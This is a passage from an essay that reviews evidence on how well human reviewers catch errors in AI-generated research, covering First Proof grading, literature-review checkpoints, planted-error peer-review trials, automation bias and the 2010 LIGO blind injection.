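In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI systems on research problems they have solved but not published. Its second batch, in June 2026, had an unusually demanding human check. The informal first batch, that February, had no official grading. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that some first-batch solutions were nearly impossible to vet. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, mathematicians soon found possible holes in one of the six solutions that OpenAI thought likely to be correct.

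*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the new procedure. The organisers collected ten problems with human proofs of at most eight pages and ran four AI systems on them without human help. One system returned nothing for problem 6 because of server errors, which left 39 solutions.

Thirty experts, three for each problem, met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June to grade them. Each solution went to two or three referees, depending on how intricate the editors thought it was. The solutions carried random animal names such as Ocelot and Badger, so the referees knew that an AI system had written each one but not which. They could ask each other to clarify a mathematical point but had to reach their own judgements. The editors then read the reports and gave each solution a single verdict:

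| Verdict | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any complaints are about style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct, or correct mathematics with poor writing or citations | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that would take significant work to fix | 3 |
| Reject | No clear way to rescue the strategy | 19 |

The first two verdicts counted as passes, so the boundary between minor and major revisions determined whether a system had solved a problem. Some referees asked where that boundary was. The editors told them to consider whether they were confident enough in a competent mathematician's ability to fix the error to accept the fix without review. This test is much easier to apply than a word like "minor", but it also means that a solution could pass before anyone had fixed its error.

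A pass reflected only the quality of the mathematics. The editors ruled that a comprehensible, correct solution had to receive at least "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations, so the verdict did not mean that a solution was nearly publishable. One solution to problem 2 received minor revisions even though it copied parts of an earlier paper almost line by line without citing it, which would probably have led a journal to reject it at once. A correct solution to problem 7 received the same verdict, although the referees agreed that it was too badly written to publish.

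The third batch, in October 2026, dealt with this by having referees score correctness, exposition and attribution separately (First Proof, 2026). First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered seven of the ten problems correctly, but that the referees judged the citations adequate in only four of its ten solutions. The organisers also introduced negative scores to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one. If that works, reviewers will have fewer false candidates to read.

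#### Disagreements between referees

The editors' summaries of the second batch describe three notable differences of opinion:

- **Problem 1, system A.** One referee called the solution essentially flawless, and the other asked for minor revisions because some statements were hard to follow. The editors chose minor revisions.
- **Problem 8, system A.** The referees debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions. It relied on a "fact" that was not in the literature. They thought the fact was probably true and even came up with ideas for proving it, but agreed that a proof would take substantial work. The editors rejected the solution.
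- **Problem 10, system C.** All three referees recommended major revisions, but one placed the solution between that and rejection. The editors chose major revisions.

None of these differences affected whether a solution passed, because both verdicts were passes in the first case and failures in the other two. The final scores were still somewhat uncertain. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that the best system solved six problems. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives six or seven, because some answers were close to a "somewhat murky" threshold. The editors' verdicts add up to six, and the missing solution to problem 6 might have been a seventh.

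Agreement between referees doesn't measure how many errors they missed. Nobody planted errors in the solutions, and if all three referees overlooked the same gap, their reports would show perfect agreement. Some of the errors they caught were hard to spot. In one solution to problem 5, a cited theorem guaranteed a property "almost everywhere", but the argument needed it everywhere. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have struggled to isolate the mistake.

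First Proof's referees also had an advantage that reviewers of new findings lack, because each problem already had a human solution that another expert had refereed. They rejected two solutions partly because these tried to prove the opposite of the known answer. A reviewer of a new theorem would have had to find the flaw in the proof to learn that its conclusion was wrong.

Thirty experts working two eight-hour days spend 480 hours on grading, or about 12 hours per solution. The referees were paid for this work, which Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, described to Scientific American as "kind of a painful, thankless task".

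### Approval steps inside research tools

An approval step inside a research tool can require far less from the person deciding. CoSLR, from Tampere University in Finland, uses language models to help a researcher write a systematic literature review, which collects and weighs all the published evidence on a question. *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) describes CoSLR's three mandatory checkpoints. The researcher must approve the search strategy before CoSLR retrieves any papers, choose which papers to include, and validate the final report before exporting it.

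| | First Proof, second batch | CoSLR |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Two or three experts, then the editors | The researcher who is writing the review |
| What they see | The full solution | Drafts, retrieved papers and the final report |
| What they answer | Is the proof correct, and if not, how hard is it to repair? | Is this good enough to continue? |
| Time | About 12 hours of expert work per solution | About 15 minutes for the whole workflow in the user study |
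| What the designers hide | Which AI system wrote the solution | Nothing comparable |
| Without a decision | No verdict | The work stops |
| What a pass means | The mathematics is correct or easy to repair | The researcher confirmed the step |

CoSLR's checkpoints stop the work until the researcher decides. But Islam and colleagues point out that a single confirmation can satisfy any checkpoint, and the record then shows only that somebody reached the step, not that they verified anything. The researcher also wants to finish the review, and no second person looks at the review.

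Between October and November 2025, 63 people tried CoSLR and filled in a questionnaire. Most were students or researchers in software engineering. They rated how far they trusted the generated summaries and reports without additional human checking, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Twenty-two people (35%) answered 4 or 5, another 22 answered 3, and 19 answered 1 or 2.

These answers measure how willing participants said they were to rely on the output. The study did not count the mistakes in the reports or how many of them each participant noticed. A person who answers 4 after fifteen minutes with a prototype might still check every reference before publishing a review under their own name, and a tired reviewer might click through the last checkpoint despite having answered 2. High trust would also be justified if the summaries were reliable enough. The researchers could measure the catch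 rate by inserting ten false statements into each report and counting how many the participants found.

Participants who trusted CoSLR's output more also tended to say that it saved them more time (a correlation of 0.30). Nobody had completed a full review, so Islam and colleagues suspect that the time estimates partly reflect a general attitude to AI. Participants who identified as researchers rated their trust at 4 or 5 less often than the others (30% against 43.5%), but this difference could easily be due to chance in such a small sample.

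The abstract cites high usability ratings from 27 participants as a sign that mandatory checkpoints did not spoil the interface. The study can't support this claim without a comparison to a version that had no checkpoints.

Islam and colleagues suggest that checkpoints should demand more effort where an unnoticed error would do more harm. For instance, a researcher might have to open a cited source or check particular claims against the evidence before accepting the final synthesis. Earlier experiments that they cite suggest a drawback, since people rated interfaces that forced them to think as less useful, even though these interfaces reduced over-reliance on AI. Islam and colleagues leave designing and testing such checkpoints to future work.

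#### Sibyl's two decisions

*Sibyl* (Rangelov) describes a system that reads published astrophysics and predicts relationships that researchers could test. An automated audit checks the claims extracted from papers, and the system compiles them into a knowledge base. A person then has to approve the knowledge base, and later the predictions derived from it. The first approval is useful because one wrong claim in the knowledge base could affect many predictions. These reviews most often catch superficial analogies, where two papers use the same term for different physics. Expert review is useful here because a search for matching words would make the same mistake.

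In a trial on X-ray binaries (pairs of stars in which a dense object such as a black hole pulls matter from its companion), Sibyl made 60 predictions from papers published before 2015. Later publications confirmed 11 of them, or 18%. Rangelov (2026) found that four of the 11 drew on papers published after the cut-off. Excluding those four from both counts gives 7 of 56, or 12.5%, which matches the most conservative estimate in the abstract.

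The automated checks were still needed alongside the human decisions. Sibyl cited one real paper for content that was not in it, and the error could not be seen from the quotation attached to the claim. Only an automated comparison of what different predictions attributed to the same paper caught the error. We also can't tell from the 18% how much the two human decisions helped. Measuring that would take a second run without them, or a count of how many rejected predictions later came true.

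### How much can people check?

If a pipeline produces 500 findings a week and each takes two hours to check, checking them all would take 1,000 hours, or 25 people working on nothing else for 40 hours a week. At First Proof's 12 hours each, it would take 150 people. FARS averaged about 67 papers a week, and reviewing those for 12 hours each would take 20 people.

A team with only five reviewers could spend 24 minutes on each of the 500 findings. It could also tighten the automated checks until only 100 findings a week reach the reviewers, though this could reject more true ones. Or it could keep the two hours per finding and check a random sample of 100.

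How likely is a sample to reveal a problem? Let *p* be the share of findings that are wrong, *c* the reviewer's catch rate and *n* the number of findings in the sample. Each sampled finding has a probability *pc* of being wrong and of the reviewer noticing, so the chance of finding nothing in the whole sample is (1 − *pc*)ⁿ, and

P(at least one detected error) = 1 − (1 − *pc*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 5%, *c* = 30% and *n* = 50, the chance is 53%. For a perfect reviewer, it would be 92%. To match that, the weaker reviewer would have to read about 170 findings instead of 50, which would take 340 hours instead of 100.

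A clean sample can therefore be misleading. As with the rejected Erdős answers, finding nothing in a random sample of 50 leaves an upper limit of about 6% on the error rate. But if the reviewer catches only 30% of errors, that limit applies only to the errors she would notice, and the real error rate could be as high as 19%.

Finding an error in the sample doesn't fix the rest of the batch either. If 5% of 500 findings are wrong, the batch has 25 errors, and a sample of 50 contains 2.5 of them on average. The weaker reviewer finds 0.75 of those. If the team removes what she finds and accepts the rest, about 24 errors remain. Sampling works better as a checkpoint on the whole batch. When a reviewer finds an error, the team holds all 500 findings until it knows the cause. Even if the batch passes, the 450 findings that nobody read should not be labeled "human-reviewed".

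These calculations also require a random sample. A reviewer who picks the most exciting papers from a tool like AIMC to check may be using her time well, but she can't use their error rate to estimate the error rate of the rest. When some errors would be much more harmful than others, the team can review every high-risk finding and a random sample of the others.

### Accountability and blame

Accountability is a common reason for asking reviewers to sign off, even if they catch only a minority of errors. *Automated Machine Learning Research via Agentic Exploration with Human Oversight*, for example, proposes that people verify the evaluation of machine-generated ideas to ensure accountability.

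Having a named person sign off on a finding is useful even if that person doesn't catch most errors. Signers have a reason to take care because their reputation is at stake, and readers know whom to ask about the finding. If it turns out to be wrong, the signer can explain what they checked and start withdrawing it. An editor who misses a subtle error can still correct the record within a day, which an anonymous pipeline might not do.

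A signature can shift blame without adding scrutiny. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites Green (2022), who compared 41 government policies on human oversight with research on how people work with computers. Green concluded that people generally could not perform the role these policies gave them. If the same is true of a scientific reviewer, the organisation can blame her for an error she had no realistic chance of catching, while the managers who set her workload escape responsibility. Her signature may also reduce scrutiny if colleagues see it and decide not to check for themselves.

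Green's study examined government policies, not scientific findings, and it doesn't show that sign-off always fails. But evidence that sign-off works is also limited. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends human gates but acknowledges that it has no strong evidence for them.

Both arguments seem right about different cases, depending largely on what the signer has the time and power to do. Suppose one reviewer must sign all 500 findings each week, which leaves her less than five minutes for each. If she is asked to sign "I have verified this finding", she has to refuse or sign something untrue. She can probably sign "I have confirmed that the automated checks ran and passed" honestly, and readers will know that no expert has studied the argument. The manager who decided that one reviewer was enough should sign a statement recording that decision, because it determined how little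 scrutiny the findings received.

The reviewer must also be able to reject a finding. An organisation can record how often its reviewers do so and whether a rejection has ever delayed a release. First Proof's referees are anonymous, but its named editors answer for the verdicts and published the referee reports along with the solutions. This lets an outside mathematician who doubts a verdict check the referees' reasons against the proof.

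## Controlled tests of whether reviewers catch errors

In ordinary work, nobody can tell what share of the errors a reviewer catches, because the total number of errors is unknown. If a proofreader marks 12 mistakes in a cookbook, the book might have contained 13 or 50.

Comparing two proofreaders' lists gives a rough estimate of how many mistakes a cookbook contains. Suppose Ana finds 12 mistakes, Ben finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. Ana caught 6 of Ben's 10, so her catch rate seems to be about 60%, and the book probably contains about 20 mistakes. But this works only if Ana and Ben miss mistakes independently. If neither knows that undercooked kidney beans are poisonous, both will miss a recipe that leaves out boiling them, and the estimate will be too low.

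To test whether reviewers catch errors, researchers plant some in a paper, keep a list of them, and count how many the reviewers report. The result applies only to the kinds of error planted, so a test that uses wrong signs doesn't show whether reviewers would notice a misread problem statement. The original paper may also contain errors, so a reviewer who reports something that isn't on the list could still be right.

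The reviewers must not remember the original paper either. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* is a pilot trial that used peer review to teach medical residents. It used papers from 2004 to 2007 that the residents were unlikely to have read during their training, and added ten errors to each, all violations of published reporting guidelines.

### Journal reviewers

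Most of the evidence comes from medical journals. Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998), in *Who reviews the reviewers?*, wrote a report of a fictitious migraine treatment trial, put ten major errors in it and sent it to the reviewers of an emergency-medicine journal. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that the *BMJ* had accepted. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) ran the largest trial, using three reports of randomised trials with nine major errors in each. They recruited 607 reviewers, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, and *Keep calm and carry on* reports how many reviewed each paper.

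| Trial | Reviews | Serious errors planted | Average found | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 203 | 10 | 3.4 | 34% |
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues | 418–522 per paper | 9 per paper | 2.6–3.0 | 29–33% |

In the worked example of 1,000 candidates, the final reviewer caught either 30% or 70% of the false findings. The detection rates in these trials are much closer to 30%. Reviewers also varied a lot. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* reports that nearly a quarter of reviewers found one error or none in what appears to be Schroter's trial.

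However, a reviewer can miss most of the errors in a paper and still reject it. Of the 199 reviewers in Baxt's trial who recommended a decision, 117 (59%) recommended rejection, 67 (34%) revision and only 15 (8%) acceptance. If a reviewer has an independent 30% chance of catching each major error, she will miss every error in a paper with ten of them less than 3% of the time, but she will miss a single fatal error 70% of the time. So for a finding with one serious flaw, the per-error catch rate is a better guide than the rejection rate.

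Even the reviewers who rejected Baxt's paper caught only 39% of its major errors. An author who fixes every problem a reviewer lists may therefore resubmit a paper that looks much better but still has most of its flaws.

#### Training and signatures

Schroter's team also tested training by randomly assigning reviewers to a workshop, a self-teaching package or no training. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004) reports that the two trained groups found an average of 3.14 and 2.96 of the nine major errors in the next paper, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group. Training helped, but the trained reviewers still missed about two thirds of the errors, and the gain had disappeared six months later.

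Godlee and colleagues tested whether reviewers find more weaknesses in a paper when they don't know who wrote it, or when they have to sign their reports. Neither made a significant difference. This is some evidence against the idea that signing makes reviewers more careful, although signing a journal report carries less risk than answering publicly for a finding.

Few controlled tests have measured whether reviewers catch errors. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* covers 22 randomised trials, of which only two used manuscripts with added errors. The other 20 used ordinary submissions, where researchers can rate the quality of a review but can't count the errors it missed.

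#### Would reviewers do as well on machine-written work?

The trials are old and tested volunteers who read medical papers. *The present and future of peer review* warns that conditions in such experiments can differ from those of real reviewing, particularly when participants know they are in an experiment. These reviewers might check more carefully than usual, or less carefully because no patient will be affected.

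The type of error probably matters more. Schroter's reviewers could find a flaw such as biased randomisation by reading the manuscript. Many of the wrong numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced came from the wrong experiment or run, which a reader can't see from the manuscript alone. I expect reviewers to catch well below 30% of such errors unless they also get the code and logs.

Journal reviewers also rarely see unchecked work. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that publication systems rest on the assumption that an author has already checked the paper and will answer for it. When an agent writes more than its user can read, nobody has checked all of it. Reviewers would then receive more errors, and more would get through even if they caught the same share as before.

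### The DiscoveryAgent experiment

*DiscoveryAgent* tested reviewers on a paper that AI agents had written about one of the system's own runs, an attempt to predict how mutations affect proteins. Language models proposed 75 misleading changes to the paper and rated how hard each would be to find. The developers then removed the easy ones, the duplicates and those that would be almost impossible to find in the time available. The remaining 36 errors all went into the paper.

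Eight participants each had one hour, which they timed themselves. The developers randomly assigned four to work with only the paper and the code. These four could search the code by keyword but not use AI tools. The other four also had the record of the agent's research and an AI auditor, a model that answers questions about a run and can find the file behind a claim.

| | Paper and code only | With the record and AI auditor |
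|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 4 | 4 |
| Findings reported per reviewer | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per reviewer | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Catch rate (out of 36) | 0.7% | 9.7% |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

Of the four reviewers without the auditor, one found a single planted error and the other three found none, for an average of 0.25. The four with the auditor found 14 in total, counting an error again each time another person found it, so together they missed at least 22 of the 36 errors.

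DiscoveryAgent's abstract describes the result as a 14-fold improvement, which is 3.50 divided by 0.25. The direction is believable, but the 14 depends on one error that one person in the group without the auditor found. If that group had found one more, the ratio would have been 7.

The groups are too small to rule out luck entirely. If the auditor made no difference, there would still be a 1 in 70 chance of random assignment putting the four best reviewers in the auditor group. More importantly, everyone reviewed the same paper, and an auditor that is good at finding 36 errors in a protein-prediction study might be less useful for an economics paper.

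The low catch rates come from a test that gave reviewers an hour to find 36 errors, or 100 seconds per error, including the time to write each one up. The developers had also removed the easy errors, which would have raised both rates if left in. So 9.7% doesn't mean that a reviewer with an auditor would usually miss nine errors in ten, given a whole day and a paper with three mistakes.

One group got both the research record and an AI to search it, so the experiment also can't separate their effects. A third group with the paper, the code and an ordinary coding assistant would have helped separate them and been closer to how many people now work. When the developers tested the auditor separately, with no human reviewers, it did much worse without the record, which suggests that the record matters.

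Nineteen of the 33 findings from the auditor group, and 20 of the 21 from the other group, matched no planted error, and nobody reports how many of these were correct. Some may be real flaws in the original paper, and others may be false alarms that would waste a researcher's time. In one session, the auditor flagged a supposed numerical error but withdrew the claim after the reviewer pointed to a figure that contradicted it. Such corrections by a human are useful, but a count of caught errors does not include them.

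The scoring looks fairly sound. GPT-5.6 Sol compared each finding with the list of errors, with no information about which group the finding came from. Over five repetitions, it gave the same matches for 53 of the 54 findings, and people settled the doubtful cases. But the developers were testing their own product, so an independent replication with more reviewers and several papers would be useful.

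### Teams checking social-science papers

A much larger experiment found that AI help can make reviewers worse at finding serious errors. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams across seven events in 2024. Each team received a published paper with its data and code, and had seven hours to reproduce some results, look for coding errors and suggest further tests of the conclusions.

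Human-only teams could not use AI, while AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as much as they liked. Members of AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT and could not read the paper, look at the data or go through the code themselves.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.36 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
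| Minor errors found per team | 1.42 | 0.94 | 0.51 |

Major errors were those that could in theory affect the paper's claims, such as a mistake in a key variable. Minor errors included problems such as a missing software package. AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as human-only teams, and this difference is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.017). The difference in the number of minor errors found could be due to chance (*p* = 0.21).

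The organisers chose papers with real coding errors that they knew about from an earlier project but had not made public. According to the published version, *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026), these included badly merged datasets, samples that differed from the description in the article, and inconsistent control variables. Using real errors makes the test more realistic, but the papers might have contained others that nobody knew about, so the results show which teams found more errors but not what share of all the errors they caught.

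Brodeur and colleagues suspect that AI-assisted teams found fewer errors because some relied on ChatGPT's suggestions instead of looking for themselves. Among AI-assisted teams, those that sent fewer prompts found more errors, though they were also less likely to reproduce the results. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, since the teams chose how much to use ChatGPT, and struggling teams may have asked it more questions. In another exploratory analysis, the gap between human-only and AI-assisted teams appeared only among those using Stata, a statistics program, and not among those using the language R, although a general tendency to over-rely on AI should have affected both.

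The participants received co-authorship regardless of how well they did, so some may not have tried very hard. The models were GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now very old, so the 37% for AI-led teams is weak evidence of what current agents can do.

DiscoveryAgent's auditor may have helped where ChatGPT did not because newer models have solved the problem, but the tasks also differed. DiscoveryAgent's planted errors contradicted a detailed record that the auditor could search. ChatGPT had no such record, and somebody had to understand what the social scientists' code was meant to do. Researchers could separate the two explanations by repeating Brodeur's experiment with current agents.

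*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a step toward such a test. Five evaluators reproduced results from 20 papers in machine learning and the social sciences, with and without an agent running GPT-5.4. They did not know which of the social-science papers earlier replicators had reproduced perfectly. But the researchers deliberately included only two papers known to fall short of that, so the design is better suited to measuring whether an agent helps with reproduction than whether people using one miss errors. All five evaluators also co-wrote the paper.

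### Why reviewers miss errors

#### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated aid over other evidence. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer that usually warned them of problems. When it failed to warn them, these students responded to only 59% of the problems. Students without the computer responded to 97% of the same problems because they were still watching the instruments.

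People can also follow a wrong suggestion. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with the help of what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had chosen its suggestions and made some wrong on purpose. Very experienced radiologists classified about 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

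Both kinds of mistake can happen in a validation pipeline. A reviewer who knows that a finding has passed three automated checks may stop looking for problems, like the students who waited for a warning. If the screen also shows a model's explanation of why the finding is correct, she may accept it even when the evidence contradicts it. Experience reduced the radiologists' errors but didn't eliminate them.

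#### Rare errors

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects, a task a bit like screening luggage. When half of the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only one image in 100 contained a tool, they missed 30%. People who rarely find anything get used to answering "nothing there", and they stop searching sooner.

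This is a problem for staged pipelines, because better automated checks leave fewer errors for the human reviewer, which may lower her catch rate. Suppose she reads 1,000 findings and does exactly as well as Wolfe's volunteers. If 500 are wrong, she misses 35, a catch rate of 93%. If only 10 are wrong, she misses 3, and her catch rate falls to 70%. The better checks are still well worth having, because fewer errors get through in total.

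These percentages may not carry over from pictures to proofs, because a mathematician spends hours checking a proof rather than judging it at a glance. But the experiment is a reason to distrust catch rates from tests that are full of errors, such as the trials described above, which put between 8 and 36 errors into a single paper. A reviewer who finds two mistakes on the first page will probably read the second page more suspiciously, whereas one who has approved 40 correct findings in a row may not be as suspicious of the next.

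#### Weak combinations of people and AI

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested whether a person and an AI system together do at least as well as either alone. It pooled 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, and expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

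The human-AI combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). So AI can help reviewers even when the reviewers make its verdicts worse. We can't tell whether this happened in the DiscoveryAgent experiment, because the developers did not report how many of the 36 errors the auditor would have found by itself.

A simple calculation shows how a combination can lose. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 70% of false findings. A person then reads every finding along with the AI's verdict. She mistakenly overrules 15% of the AI's correct rejections, and because she mostly trusts its approvals, she catches only 10% of the errors it missed. Together they catch

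0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 62.5%.

The AI alone would have caught 70%. If she had kept all its rejections and caught 30% of what it missed, they would have caught 79% together.

Who was better to begin with made a large difference. When people alone outperformed the AI, adding the AI improved on both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, adding people made its results worse (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single study:

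| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the AI. People who can barely tell fake reviews from real ones also can't judge whether the AI's suggestions are good. If this is right, a human checkpoint will lose value as models become better than reviewers at a task, even if the reviewers are as careful as ever.

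Brodeur's teams don't fit the pattern. Human-only teams found far more major errors than AI-led teams, so we would expect from the pooled results that combining people with ChatGPT would produce a gain, but there was a loss. One experiment can easily differ from an average, especially since the results Vaccaro and colleagues pooled varied greatly. The experiments they pooled were also published between January 2020 and June 2023, before most of the agents in this field existed, and few resemble a week spent checking a proof.

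Evidence from medicine is similar. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies, in which AI generally helped clinicians, but a clinician and AI working together outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. In a randomised test by Guido and colleagues, people working with AI to screen cancer patients for clinical trials were as accurate as people reading the charts by hand and much faster, which is a good result for a team with a long queue.

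### Tests of remedies

One popular remedy is to have reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two related designs, one that made people wait for the answer and one that showed it only if they asked. The 199 participants had to choose which ingredient to replace in a meal. Taken together, the three designs reduced how often people followed bad advice, compared with showing them the AI's answer and an explanation, but did not eliminate the problem. Participants also liked these designs less.

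Deciding first can also make people less willing to accept advice. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI advice. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the advice were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Whether this helps or harms depends on how often the AI is right. In a validation pipeline, the provisional answer also preserves an independent opinion that the team can compare with the AI's.

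Liu and colleagues found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other. This doesn't necessarily conflict with having reviewers decide first, since a reviewer can write down her own view, look at the AI's reasons, and then work out why she and the AI disagree.

Across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to how well people and AI did together. They think it would be better to give each side only the parts of a task that it does best. For example, a program could check that every number in a paper matches the right run, and a person could decide whether the experiment answers the question. Only three of the 106 experiments tried a fixed division of this kind. The average effect was positive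 (*g* = 0.22), but so uncertain that the true effect could easily be zero or negative.

An obvious remedy for missing rare errors is to show reviewers errors more often. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues, 2007), volunteers missed fewer rare targets after short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback. Airport screening systems similarly add images of fictional weapons to the X-rays of real bags.

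A research team could mix planted false findings into its reviewers' normal queue. This would keep the reviewers alert and also measure their catch rate under realistic conditions. It takes a fair number of plants, however. To measure a catch rate of about 30% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a team needs about

1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.1² ≈ 81

planted errors. At two a week, that would take most of a year. The team also has to keep a reliable list of the plants, so that none of them ends up in a publication.

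### The 2010 blind injection

The best-known test of this kind in physics used a planted signal. In 2010, nobody had yet directly observed gravitational waves, the tiny distortions of space that the LIGO detectors in the United States and the Virgo detector in Italy were built to measure. A few authorised people could secretly move the detectors' mirrors to imitate a real signal, and everyone else knew that this might happen but not when.

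On 16 September 2010, a fake signal resembling two dense objects spiralling into each other was planted in the data from gravitational-wave detectors as a test. Software flagged it within minutes, and people called it the Big Dog because it seemed to come from the direction of the constellation Canis Major. Over the next six months, the scientists checked the instruments, estimated that noise would produce such a strong candidate less than once in 7,000 years, and prepared a paper announcing the discovery. They learned that the signal had been planted when they met to open the "envelope" in March 2011.

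The exercise tested much more than the software. Because the Big Dog entered through the mirrors, it had to pass through most of the instrument, the data analysis, months of argument and a collective decision to publish. It got through every stage, but a real signal could have been lost at any of them, for instance if cautious scientists had kept asking for one more check.

But one success can't establish a detection rate. If the whole process had detected only one signal in ten, there would still have been a 10% chance of this result. The signal was also strong and had a shape the scientists knew how to simulate. A weak signal, or one from a source nobody had thought of, might have been missed.

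The injection also did not test how well the collaboration would reject a false alarm, because an organisation that accepted everything would have passed. The Big Dog was designed to be indistinguishable from a real signal, and only the sealed record could show otherwise, so the scientists were supposed to accept it. It tested whether the collaboration would accept a true finding, while the peer-review trials tested whether reviewers would catch errors.

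To estimate false alarms, the scientists shifted the data from one detector by several seconds relative to another and searched again. A real gravitational wave reaches all the detectors within a fraction of a second, so any matches in the shifted data had to be coincidences. The figure of once in 7,000 years came from this method. It accounts for chance coincidences between unrelated noise, but not for disturbances that affect both detectors at once, which the scientists had to look for separately.

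## What human review has caught and missed in real projects

The gravitational-wave scientists could open an envelope to learn whether their candidate was real. Most projects have no such check, so a wrong finding that passes review stands until someone else notices the mistake.

Suppose research groups publish 1,000 machine-discovered findings, of which 100 are wrong. Outsiders examine one finding in five and notice half of the errors in those. They report 10 errors, so the apparent error rate is 1% when the real rate is 10%. If outsiders examine twice as many findings the next year, the number of reported errors will double, even if the findings are no worse.

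In mathematics, far more AI-assisted results are now claimed than independently checked. For *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) collected all 32,944 mathematics submissions to arXiv between 1 March and 20 August 2026 and used a language model to search them for statements about AI use. In 1,712 papers, the authors disclosed that AI had contributed to the mathematics itself, for instance by constructing a proof. Such papers rose from 1.4% of submissions in March to 14.1% in August.

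These papers yielded 717 records of named open problems, and the model labelled 510 of them (71%) as fully resolved. It based the labels on the authors' own descriptions, and Jin and colleagues warn that the labels are not independent verification, so the share of problems actually solved could be much lower.

Failed attempts can also be missing from the record. When OpenAI published its ten proofs in August 2026, it gave the cost of finding them. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had paid to attempt without solving. Ten solutions from 12 problems would suggest a much higher success rate than ten from 4,000.

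### OpenAI's first attempt at First Proof

On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians set the first batch of First Proof problems. They had already solved all ten and kept the solutions encrypted until 14 February. That day, OpenAI posted attempts at all ten. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that he and his colleagues believed six of them had "a high chance of being correct", according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*.

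OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes how the company produced its answers in what it calls a fast sprint. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked promising. They also set up exchanges between the model and ChatGPT to verify and tidy the proofs, and asked the model to expand or clarify some proofs after experts commented on them. For some problems, people picked the best of a few attempts.

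OpenAI first thought its proof of problem 2 was likely to be correct. By 20 February it no longer thought so, because of the organisers' official commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians. It still thought that at least five proofs (for problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) were probably correct, and several others remained under review.

Unlike OpenAI's reviewers, the organisers already had a correct proof. The reviewers' familiarity with each field may also have mattered. James Lee, a researcher at OpenAI, said that problems 4 and 6 came from fields that many of his colleagues knew, and both proofs were still on the list on 20 February. But he did not say how well his colleagues knew the field of problem 2, and two problems would be weak evidence anyway.

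One of the six proofs was rejected, but the other five were only probably correct, so OpenAI's reviewers may have let through more than one wrong proof. Calculating their false pass rate would also require the number of wrong proofs they had declined to endorse.

Picking the best of several attempts, like allowing repeated revisions, gives wrong proofs more chances to pass. In the organisers' own tests, AI models produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only those for problems 9 and 10 were correct. Scientific American adds that a nearly identical proof for problem 9 already existed.

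### An objection that turned out to be wrong

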